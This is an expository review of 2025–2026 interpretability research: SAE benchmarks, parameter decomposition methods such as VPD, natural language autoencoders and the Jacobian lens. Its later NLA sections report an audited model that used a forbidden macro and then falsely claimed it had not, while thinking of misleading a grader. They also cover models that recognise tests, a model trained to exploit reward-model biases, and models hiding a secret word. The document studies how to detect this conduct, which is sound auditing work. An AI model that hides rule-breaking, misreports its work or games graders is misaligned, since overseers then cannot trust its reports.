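*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of SAEBench published in May, provides evidence against the metrics. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. For one-feature probing, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, and the headline gap was only 0.03. Korznikov's team averaged over three seeds, which lowers that threshold, but their own significance test did not find the gap significant either. A newer version of the probing test, based on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, can detect differences of 0.004. Repeating the comparison with random SAEs on that version would be a much more sensitive test.

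Chanin also checked the metrics on synthetic SAEs whose true quality was known. Probing scores rose with the quality of the dictionary, so they carry some information about recovered features. However, when the probe could use 16 features, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, even though some matched the true directions much better than others. Two other SAEBench tests did much worse. One measures how well deleting features removes a misleading association from a classifier, and it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

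SAEs also fall short on synthetic data in which every feature is a straight direction, as the SAE method assumes. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark from February 2026, places 16,384 such features in 768 dimensions. Many of them form hierarchies, in which "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and some tend to occur together. No SAE design recovered the features fully, and the usual explanation, that real models may not represent concepts as directions, does not apply here. As detectors of individual features, the best SAEs reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes. However, each SAE had only 4,096 features, so none could have represented all 16,384. The benchmark uses smaller SAEs on the reasoning that a real model has more features than any SAE.

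This benchmark is easier for SAEs in one respect. Its rarest features are active about once in 2,000 samples, while roughly half of the features in Korznikov's second dataset are active less often. Nobody knows which distribution is closer to that of the features in a real language model.

Korznikov's team recommends that anyone who proposes a new SAE design also train the three random versions and report the gap on each test. Training one SAE took about 12 hours on a single A100 chip, so the check is practical at that scale. The team did not run the check on transcoders, so the results may not extend to attribution graphs.

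### Matryoshka SAEs and other repairs

The best-known repair, the Matryoshka SAE, addresses absorption. It puts the features in a fixed order and trains several nested dictionaries at once, for example the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the features after it, and the loss adds up their errors:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

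where x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary and x̂ₙ is the one from all the features. Some versions add a sparsity penalty for each dictionary.

Suppose the smallest Matryoshka dictionary contains the general feature for words that start with S but not the feature for "short". In an ordinary SAE, the "short" feature would absorb the general one. The smallest dictionary can represent the first letter of "short" only by activating the general feature, so leaving that feature off raises the loss. Training therefore tends to put general concepts early in the order and keep them active where they apply, but this makes the full dictionary's reconstruction worse.

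Studies disagree on whether the design also recovers more true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best feature recovery of the five designs they tested, despite poor reconstruction. On the same benchmark, Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka ranked last of four, with an average similarity to the true features of 0.31 when 20 features were active, compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.64 for TopK.

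The teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, and the first team did not test TopK. Matryoshka SAEs also do worse when few features are active, because many of their features then never fire. This may partly explain the low score at 20, but it does not obviously explain why Matryoshka was still last at 100. Korznikov's team did not test Matryoshka SAEs against random versions on Gemma or Llama.

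Another repair replaces the encoder with Matching Pursuit, which picks the feature that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left. The resulting SAE had the best reconstructions on *SynthSAEBench* but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used fewer dimensions, so that the true directions overlapped more, its reconstructions improved but its features got worse. It seems to use accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct activations, which supports Bricken and colleagues' choice of a simple encoder.

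Current tests may be unable to detect smaller improvements. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design on Gemma 2 2B, with three seeds each, and scored them on 34 measures. The variants differed by more than chance could explain on only seven measures, four of them for reconstruction. On several others, including the older one-feature probing test, a different variant came first with each seed.

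## January 2025 to May 2026: splitting a model's weights into parts

The random baselines left it unclear how far a dictionary of features reflects anything a model learned. Three papers published between January 2025 and May 2026 divide a model's weights into parts instead of using such a dictionary. The goal is a division in which only a few parts matter on any one input. The approach works on an existing model, whereas OpenAI's weight-sparse models need training from scratch. Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, who worked on all three papers, first at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire, call it parameter decomposition.

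### The case for looking at weights

A model's weights perform its computation and its activations are the results, so a list of the features active at each layer does not explain how the model got from one layer's features to the next. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, also argue that a dictionary can contain features that are not basic to the model's computation. Their example is a layer that only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. This is a single step, but a transcoder can describe it with more and more features, each for a narrower kind of input, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The extra features reflect patterns in the data. Heap and colleagues got describable features from networks with random weights, which fits this concern.

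Larger dictionaries also make circuits harder to read. Doubling the number of features on both sides of a layer quadruples the number of possible connections, even though the layer itself has not changed.

Dictionaries also don't explain how features are arranged. In one SAE, the feature for Einstein pointed in a similar direction to features for physics, German subjects and famous people, but an SAE treats these features as separate units. Braun and colleagues suspect that the Einstein feature points partly towards physics because the model applies the same physics-related mechanisms to everything in that direction.

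A transcoder is also usually much wider than the layer it replaces and may use a different nonlinear function. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that these differences make it hard to turn an explanation into a precise change to the model's weights, or to predict what the model will do on a different kind of text.

These arguments identify weaknesses in activation-based methods but do not show that weights divide neatly. The researchers assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and they accept that otherwise nobody could separate it into parts that do different things.

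### Components that add up to the weights

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats a network's weights as one long list of numbers and writes it as a sum of other lists of the same length, called parameter components. Suppose a model has stored the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues expect a single component to hold all of those weights. Removing that component should change the output when the model uses the fact, and only then.

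The method has three aims, and each has its own training loss:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights. The loss is the mean squared difference between their sum and those weights.
- **Minimality:** as few components as possible are needed on any one input. The training program uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network with only the top-ranked components and penalises any change in the output.
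- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little machinery as possible. The loss penalises a component for having a high rank, summed over all its matrices.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write to. A rank-one matrix measures how much of its input lies along one direction and writes that amount along another. Together, the three aims favour the shortest description of what the network does on each input.

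Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks, starting with the model by Elhage and colleagues that stores five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. If only the third feature is active, only the third column matters, so a matrix that keeps this column and sets the rest to zero gives nearly the same output. There are five such matrices, each of rank one, and they add up to the original. Standard ways of factoring a matrix could find at most two parts, because the original has rank two.

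The method found all five. Their directions were almost exactly right, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but their lengths were about 89% of the true ones. This resembles the shrinkage that a sparsity penalty causes in SAEs. Braun and colleagues suspect the cause is a conflict between the minimality and simplicity losses.

A second network had 50 neurons and had to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. The method found a component for each function, and each component used largely the same neurons for its function as the original network did. When the researchers switched off half of the components at a time, the error rose only slightly if the components for the active inputs stayed on, but sharply if they did not. Some components also partly computed a second function, and this was more common in a version of the network with the neurons split between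 two layers.

It is unclear how much this network resembles a real one. Braun and colleagues suspected that it depended less on sparse inputs than superposition would, so they used a separate term, "compressed computation". Bhagat and colleagues later titled a study *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*.

The method needed too much memory to run on larger networks. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the number of weights. The method was also fragile, because the researchers had to choose in advance how many components to keep active and often needed a lot of tuning to find the right solution. For the five-feature network, they had to change how they calculated the contributions, and this change did not help elsewhere.

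### Testing importance with random masks

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with small ones. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Subcomponent i takes the dot product of the input with vᵢ and outputs uᵢ scaled by the result. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers to store, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which allows superposition.

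The new method also drops the gradient estimates and the fixed number of active components. A small trained network predicts a causal importance g for each subcomponent on each input. A value of 1 means that the model needs the whole subcomponent, and 0 means that it can do without it. During training, the program multiplies every subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the subcomponent acts at 60% of its strength. With g at 0.2, the mask can fall anywhere between 0.2 and 1. With g at 1, it is always 1.

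One loss penalises any difference between the outputs of the masked network and the original. Another penalises high values of g, because the program could otherwise set every g to 1 and never mask anything. A g of 0 adds little to the first loss only if the output stays nearly the same whether the subcomponent's mask is 0, 1 or anything in between. Otherwise, random masks would keep changing the output, and training would raise g.

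Random masks also detect subcomponents that cancel each other out. Suppose one adds 3 to some number inside the model and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that switches off all the unimportant subcomponents together could wrongly count both as unimportant. With random masks of 0.9 and 0.2, the first adds 2.7 and the second subtracts 0.6, which leaves an error of 2.1. Training can avoid such errors only by giving both a high importance.

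Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the earlier tests and added harder ones:

| Toy network | Attribution-based method | Stochastic method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Right directions, 89% of true length | Right directions, 99% of true length |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Right directions, 94% of true length | Right directions, 101% of true length |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, with an added identity matrix | Failed | 5 subcomponents for the features, 2 for the identity matrix |
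| 100 functions, 50 neurons in one layer | 100 parts in the input matrix, 100 in the output matrix | 100 parts in the input matrix, 1 in the output matrix |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons in three layers | Struggled with more than two layers | 102 parts in the input matrices, 1 in the output matrices |

The identity matrix is a test for feature splitting because a transcoder could describe it with any number of narrow features, even though it only passes its input on unchanged. The stochastic method used only two subcomponents, the fewest that can add up to an identity matrix of rank two.

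The two methods give different results for the output matrix of the 100-function network. The stochastic method split it into 50 subcomponents, but these were important on the same inputs, so Bushnaq and colleagues count them as one mechanism. They think the earlier method found 100 parts because of a bad choice of how many components to keep active. But they did not know the right answer beforehand, so this matrix does not test whether the stochastic method recovers a known mechanism.

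The stochastic method also gave roughly 100 parts when the penalty on importance was too strong. The Goodfire team later found that this splitting largely disappeared once masks could no longer fall slightly below zero. The number of mechanisms the method finds in a matrix can therefore depend on a small detail of training. In the networks with several layers, the results also varied with the random seed.

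### Worst-case masks and a small language model

Other researchers applied the stochastic method to one layer of GPT-2 small, but nobody had used it on a whole language model. Random masks also have a weakness in large models, because with thousands of subcomponents, a random draw will almost never pick the combination that does the most damage.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published by Goodfire in May 2026, addresses both problems with adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). As well as drawing random masks, the training program uses gradient ascent on the error to search for the values of r that change the output most. It then adjusts the subcomponents and importance values so that those masks change the output less. Since every mask still lies between g and 1, the search can weaken a subcomponent only as far as its importance value allows.

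The team also added a penalty on how often each subcomponent is important, because being rank-one does not guarantee that a subcomponent does only one job. Two mechanisms that respond to different inputs but write in the same direction u combine into a single rank-one matrix:

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

The new penalty rises slightly faster than frequency, so one subcomponent that matters on 2% of tokens gets a larger penalty than two that matter on 1% each combined. Training therefore tends to keep the two mechanisms in separate subcomponents.

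The part of a matrix that the subcomponents don't capture goes into a remainder, whose importance is fixed at zero. The masks can remove this remainder at any time, so training discourages decompositions that leave useful computation in it.

The team decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million weights, trained on a large public text dataset. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these were ever meaningfully important, and on average 205 were active at each token position.

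To predict importance, the team replaced the small separate networks with one transformer that takes activations from every layer. Based on the dimensions in the team's appendix, this transformer has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The team tests the transformer's predictions by masking, but nobody has explained how it makes them.

### How well the parts reproduce the model

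The team measured the loss on new text with different masks, leaving out the remainder each time. They also recorded how far through its own training the original model had reached the same loss:

| Weights used | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |
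| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |

With only the important subcomponents, the model therefore performs like one trained much less. OpenAI's largest SAE worsened GPT-4's predictions by a similar amount, although it replaced only one layer. The Goodfire team considers this comparison favourable to VPD, which replaces matrices in every layer, but the comparison is rough because GPT-4 is much larger.

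Worst-case masks do far more damage. The team measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore ruin the model's predictions.

To compare VPD with transcoders, the team replaced all four MLP layers at once. At a given level of sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did, and this held for all three ways the team counted active parts. But the team had trained VPD on the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations. When the team trained all the methods on the same objective, VPD was no longer consistently better. The team still sees an advantage for VPD because its results depended less on the training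 objective, while the transcoders did well mainly on the objective they were trained on.

VPD was less prone to feature splitting than transcoders. The team trained four versions, the largest with eight times as many subcomponents as the smallest, and the number in use stayed about the same. With transcoders, larger dictionaries led to more features in use, and a further check indicated that the additional features were splits of existing ones.

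The team compared how understandable the parts were by asking a language model to find the odd one out among several texts on which a part was active and one on which it was not. VPD subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder features trained in the usual way, but only after the team ignored importance values below 0.1. This cut-off is reasonable because such low values contribute little to the decomposed model's performance, but it also favors VPD in the comparison.

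### Attention spread over several heads

VPD splits attention matrices the same way it splits MLP matrices, which transcoders cannot do. It splits the query and key matrices into subcomponents, so an attention score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of query and key subcomponents. Most subcomponents spanned several heads.

One pair in the second layer was active on nearly every token and made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query half of this pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents barely changed it. A researcher studying one head at a time would have seen only part of this mechanism.

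Another query subcomponent responded to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it was usually important only after words such as "it" or "there". It worked with two key subcomponents that responded to those words, and it had little effect without a matching key. Knowing when a subcomponent responds is therefore not enough to know when it matters. The mechanism was also crude, and it sometimes made the model attend from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

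### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, the team lowered as many importance values as possible while keeping "her" likely, even under worst-case masks, which left 150 subcomponents. They then used gradients to estimate each subcomponent's direct effect on the others and drew an attribution graph.

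The strongest path begins at "princess". Two subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to the word, and one of them is also active on female names and text about women. In the last layer, attention carries this information from "princess" to "lost", and an output subcomponent there raises the probability of "her". The query and key subcomponents in this attention step are active on almost every token and attend to recent words, so the step is not specific to gender. When the team removed the output subcomponent from the original model, "his" became the most likely next word.

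The second path begins at "lost". Subcomponents in the first MLP layer that respond to verbs feed into the third MLP layer, where other subcomponents promote pronouns that could follow.

The team repeated the search without requiring the circuit to withstand random or worst-case masks. This time only six subcomponents remained, and they formed almost the same two paths:

| Masks on subcomponents outside the circuit | "her" with 6 subcomponents | "her" with 150 subcomponents |
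|---|---|---|
| All switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Worst case | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small circuit predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does, and it still predicts "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". It leaves out the parts that suppress other predictions, but a researcher relying on tests like these could easily mistake it for the whole explanation. The team thinks many published circuits have the same fault, because researchers found them by switching off everything else. Drori's work on weight-sparse models had raised a similar concern. The larger circuit is also incomplete, since it falls short of the original 0.586 under worst-case masks.

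A second example gives better evidence that the harsher test is more accurate. The model completes "< u , v" with ">" at a probability of 0.547. When the team removed the circuit's output subcomponents in one attention layer from the original model, the probability fell to 0.015. Removing them from the circuit gave a similar result, 0.021, under the harsher test, which uses worst-case masks. With everything outside the circuit turned off instead, the probability stayed near 1.

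The graph for "her" estimates how strongly one part affected another on this prompt, but it is not the model's algorithm, since nobody could calculate the output from the graph alone. Its gradient-based estimates can also be too low, for example when an attention head already gives almost all its attention to one token.

### Editing the weights by hand

If subcomponents are real parts of a model, changing one should have a predictable effect. The team chose a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces.

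The team compared the manual edit with LoRA finetuning. LoRA trained on ten examples changed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but changed the model's predictions elsewhere more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. The team chose emoticons because the model had subcomponents devoted almost entirely to them, so other edits would probably be harder. Google DeepMind's standard is that a new method should beat the simpler one, and VPD did not when enough examples were available. The team thinks VPD could still be useful where good training examples are scarce, or where people need to understand the edit.

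### What low importance proves

A low importance value means that the model's output would stay about the same without the subcomponent, provided the important ones remain. The subcomponent may still have contributed to the original output. Suppose two subcomponents do the same job and either would be enough. VPD can give one an importance of 1 and the other 0, and every permitted mask will leave the output intact. The second would look irrelevant, although it may have done half the work in the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues raise a related difficulty with self-repair.

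Training also measures a subcomponent's importance only by its effect on the model's predictions. If the model computes something that does not affect its predictions on the text being tested, the subcomponents involved can count as unimportant for that text. This would matter to an auditor looking for a goal that affects behaviour only in rare situations.

Subcomponents in superposition interfere slightly with one another, so a thorough enough search for harmful masks can combine many tiny effects until the output changes. Requiring a decomposition to be robust to every such combination might mean treating nearly everything as important. The Goodfire team has no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, but suggests requiring as much as people need for the changes they plan to make.

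### What counts as one mechanism

The researchers chose rank-one subcomponents partly because they take little memory to store. A real mechanism may need several of them in different matrices, so the Goodfire team groups subcomponents that tend to be important at the same token position. This grouping can miss mechanisms whose parts act at different positions, such as induction heads. It also depends on a setting that the team did not tune carefully, and most of the published analysis uses ungrouped subcomponents.

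The team has no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, so it uses rank and frequency as substitutes. It adds in a footnote that talk of a network's true mechanisms assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy models. Researchers may also have less need for any learned decomposition of MLP layers if, as work by Arora, Wu and colleagues suggests, ordinary MLP neurons are already as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features. Using neurons would not help with attention spread over several heads, though.

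The size of the circuits is also a concern. A partial explanation of one pronoun in a four-layer model took 150 subcomponents, and the team did not try to understand them all. This fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument that a short explanation of a large model must leave things out. The team hopes to automate the tracing of such circuits.

Scale is the most immediate limit, since the decomposed model is tiny by current standards and the importance network is already much larger than the model. The team suggests reducing the work by decomposing a model only on a narrow kind of text, or by decomposing only the change in weights that finetuning produces.

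## May to October 2026: reading activations as words

Circuits like Goodfire's take a lot of work to read. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods whose output a person can read directly. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. The Jacobian lens turns it into a ranked list of words.

Researchers had already tried several ways to read activations as words. A model scores possible next tokens by multiplying its final residual stream by an output matrix, and the logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer. Others inserted an activation into a prompt and had a model describe it, or trained models called activation oracles to answer questions about activations. Researchers can train activation oracles only on cases where they already know the answer, for example because an earlier instruction contained it. In *Natural Language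 Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) wanted a method that learns without known answers and can reveal information nobody thought to ask about.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, gets a prompt asking it to describe an activation h, with h itself in place of one token's embedding. It writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only that text. It keeps just the layers up to the one h came from, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ. Training lowers

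loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where every h has length one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because the researchers have the right answer, h. The verbaliser can't learn that way, since it affects the loss only through words it picks at random. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with a reward that rises as the error falls.

A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it wasn't trained on such inputs. The researchers therefore give both copies a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at that point. Both copies first train on these pairs of activations and descriptions, which typically brings the explained variance to 0.3–0.4. Joint training then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

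### Why good reconstruction does not make the text true

An accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but its sentences may still be false. For example, training could lead the two copies to use a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text turned into gibberish while reconstruction improved. To check the finished NLAs for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French before the reconstructor read them. Explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

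False sentences can help the reconstruction too. On a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. The name presumably still conveyed the text's general subject to the reconstructor. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the subject hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy.

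The descriptions read like accounts of thinking partly because, for the warm start, the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to imagine a model's thinking. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The auditors suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This is good evidence for the method, because the descriptions led to a discovery that the auditors could check without them.

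One case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to check. The model used a macro after being told not to, then wrote a line of code claiming that it had used none. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which its output never mentioned.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied awareness of grading in a toy test on Opus 4.6. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited a description that said even numbers were rewarded, changing the reward to a penalty. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two results. This produced odd answers more often than steering in a random direction did, although the edit named no number. The descriptions therefore captured something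 that affected the choice. The behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

To measure how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without mentioning it, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of its responses and generated a description for each token. Another model judged whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. Its judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples.

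Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. Two of 50 internal coding sessions (4%) also counted as aware, but both were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated 4% as the noise level and found higher rates on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those, the model never wrote that it was being tested.

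A response counts if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so rare mistakes could add up to a high rate. If one description in 1,000 were wrong by chance, about 5% of responses would count. Chance is unlikely to explain the 26%, because the rate on real conversations is low. However, a description also counts if it says the text matches the format of SWE-bench, and a model can recognise a familiar format without changing how it behaves.

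The researchers could not observe what the model believed, so they tested the measure by trying to change those beliefs. Steering towards awareness of testing raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic left the rate equal or lower on all eleven evaluations in that test, though several differences were within the noise. The measured rate therefore moves in the expected direction, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model is aware of being tested. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly wrote about it, apparently because the relevant passage often fell outside the 50 tokens. The researchers also accept that linear probes, or asking the model afterwards, might detect the same thing.

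### An automated audit

The researchers next tested whether NLAs help an auditor find a hidden goal. They used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Lindsey and colleagues had studied, which exploits biases it believes reward models have. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned this model and, depending on the test, could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. The agent succeeded if its report identified the common cause of the model's odd behaviors.

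Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual biases but none for the idea that connected them.

Several choices helped the NLA. The researchers trained both tools on general text, but the NLA started as a copy of the target model, so it already had what that model had learned about the biases. A developer could do the same in a real audit. The choice of layer was less realistic, because the researchers used the one where Lindsey and colleagues had already located a feature for these biases. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers had also changed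 an earlier study's grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals.

The NLA did not help when the agent could search only the pretraining documents, which described the biases openly. It helped when the agent could search all the training data, because the agent then tended to look in the later stages of training and miss those documents. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found in any setting.

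### Objections and the authors' answers

NLA descriptions often contain made-up details. One description of a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Such errors stayed about as common throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes instead of details, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming findings with other methods. They found that claims about a text were more often true when they recurred, but they could not test this for claims about a model's internal reasoning, which may be wrong in other ways.

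A second objection is that nobody can trace a phrase back to the part of the activation that produced it. The verbaliser is a language model and can draw on its own training, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. It might, for instance, recognise a benchmark from signs that the target model did not use. The researchers call this the most worrying possibility, but they speculate that the verbaliser has less room for such inference than a model reading the whole conversation, because it receives only one activation. They add that an NLA may be able to read information that SAEs and linear probes miss because the information is not encoded along a linear direction.

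Some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, may be impossible to put into words. The researchers don't know how serious this problem is, but say it has not yet held back their audits. Compute already limits the audits, because each description takes about 500 tokens, which makes describing every token impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anthropic says it is working on versions that are more reliable and need less compute.

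Outside critics focus on what the reconstruction score measures. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev, who had independently developed a very similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev took the high score as a sign that the two halves worked together, not that the descriptions were good. A description can identify an activation without explaining what it represents.

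*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection in its title. It adds that the reconstructor reaches the state of a model reading a description, not the state under study, and that a learned map then converts the result. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes judging each claim separately and repeating the reconstruction with a reader that was not trained alongside the verbaliser. If the verbaliser relies on a private code, the reconstruction should be much worse with such a reader.

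Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on their tests of the descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this with tests of knowledge that a model can't or won't state when asked, such as the native language of someone writing in English. The study trains NLAs on Qwen3-8B and asks that model directly, in 32 wordings, to check that the knowledge is hidden.

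Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested models that others had finetuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's and had an NLA describe the difference, which revealed the word for most of the models. This result is useful to auditors because the secret word was known and did not have to appear in the text.

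### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The older logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. The J-lens corrects this by estimating what later layers usually do with a direction before the model turns it into words.

If h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, the researchers calculate how a small change in it alters the final layer's stream at that position and every later one. They average the resulting Jacobians over positions and 1,000 prompts:

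J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

scores = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

W is the model's output matrix, norm is its final normalisation, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. Setting J(ℓ) to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

In an invented example with two-dimensional activations, the output direction for "web" is (1, 0), the one for "spider" is (0, 1), and later layers usually turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). For the activation (1, 0), the logit lens ranks "web" first and the J-lens ranks "spider" first. If the later layers produced (0, 1) in half of all contexts and (0, −1) in the other half, their average would be zero and the J-lens would show neither word.

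Each word in the vocabulary has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. The J-space of a layer is the set of activations that can be made by adding together a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. The J-space held readable content from a little over a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output.

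### Swapping one thought for another

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two values and left the rest unchanged. The model then answered 6. On 50 such two-step questions, a swap produced the answer that matched the swapped-in word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

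The researchers tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They derived directions for concepts without using the lens, split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. In one test, the model named an item it had just thought of, such as a sport. The other test used 90 two-step questions.

| What they swapped | New item among the five likeliest words | New answer to a two-step question |
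|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The results in the first column partly follow from the definition of J-lens vectors, which are the directions that make a model more likely to say a word. The second column is stronger evidence, because the answer is a different word from the one swapped. The vector for "spider" might still contain a small component of the vector for "8", but swaps of the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which makes that explanation less likely.

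Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, the model could name its language or give the word for "hello" in it. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed both answers, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across many layers. Performance on two-step reasoning fell to almost nothing, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were hardly affected. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its steps.

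### Is it a workspace?

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space works similarly. A single swap of France for China can change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The researchers can't say whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions the lens misses.

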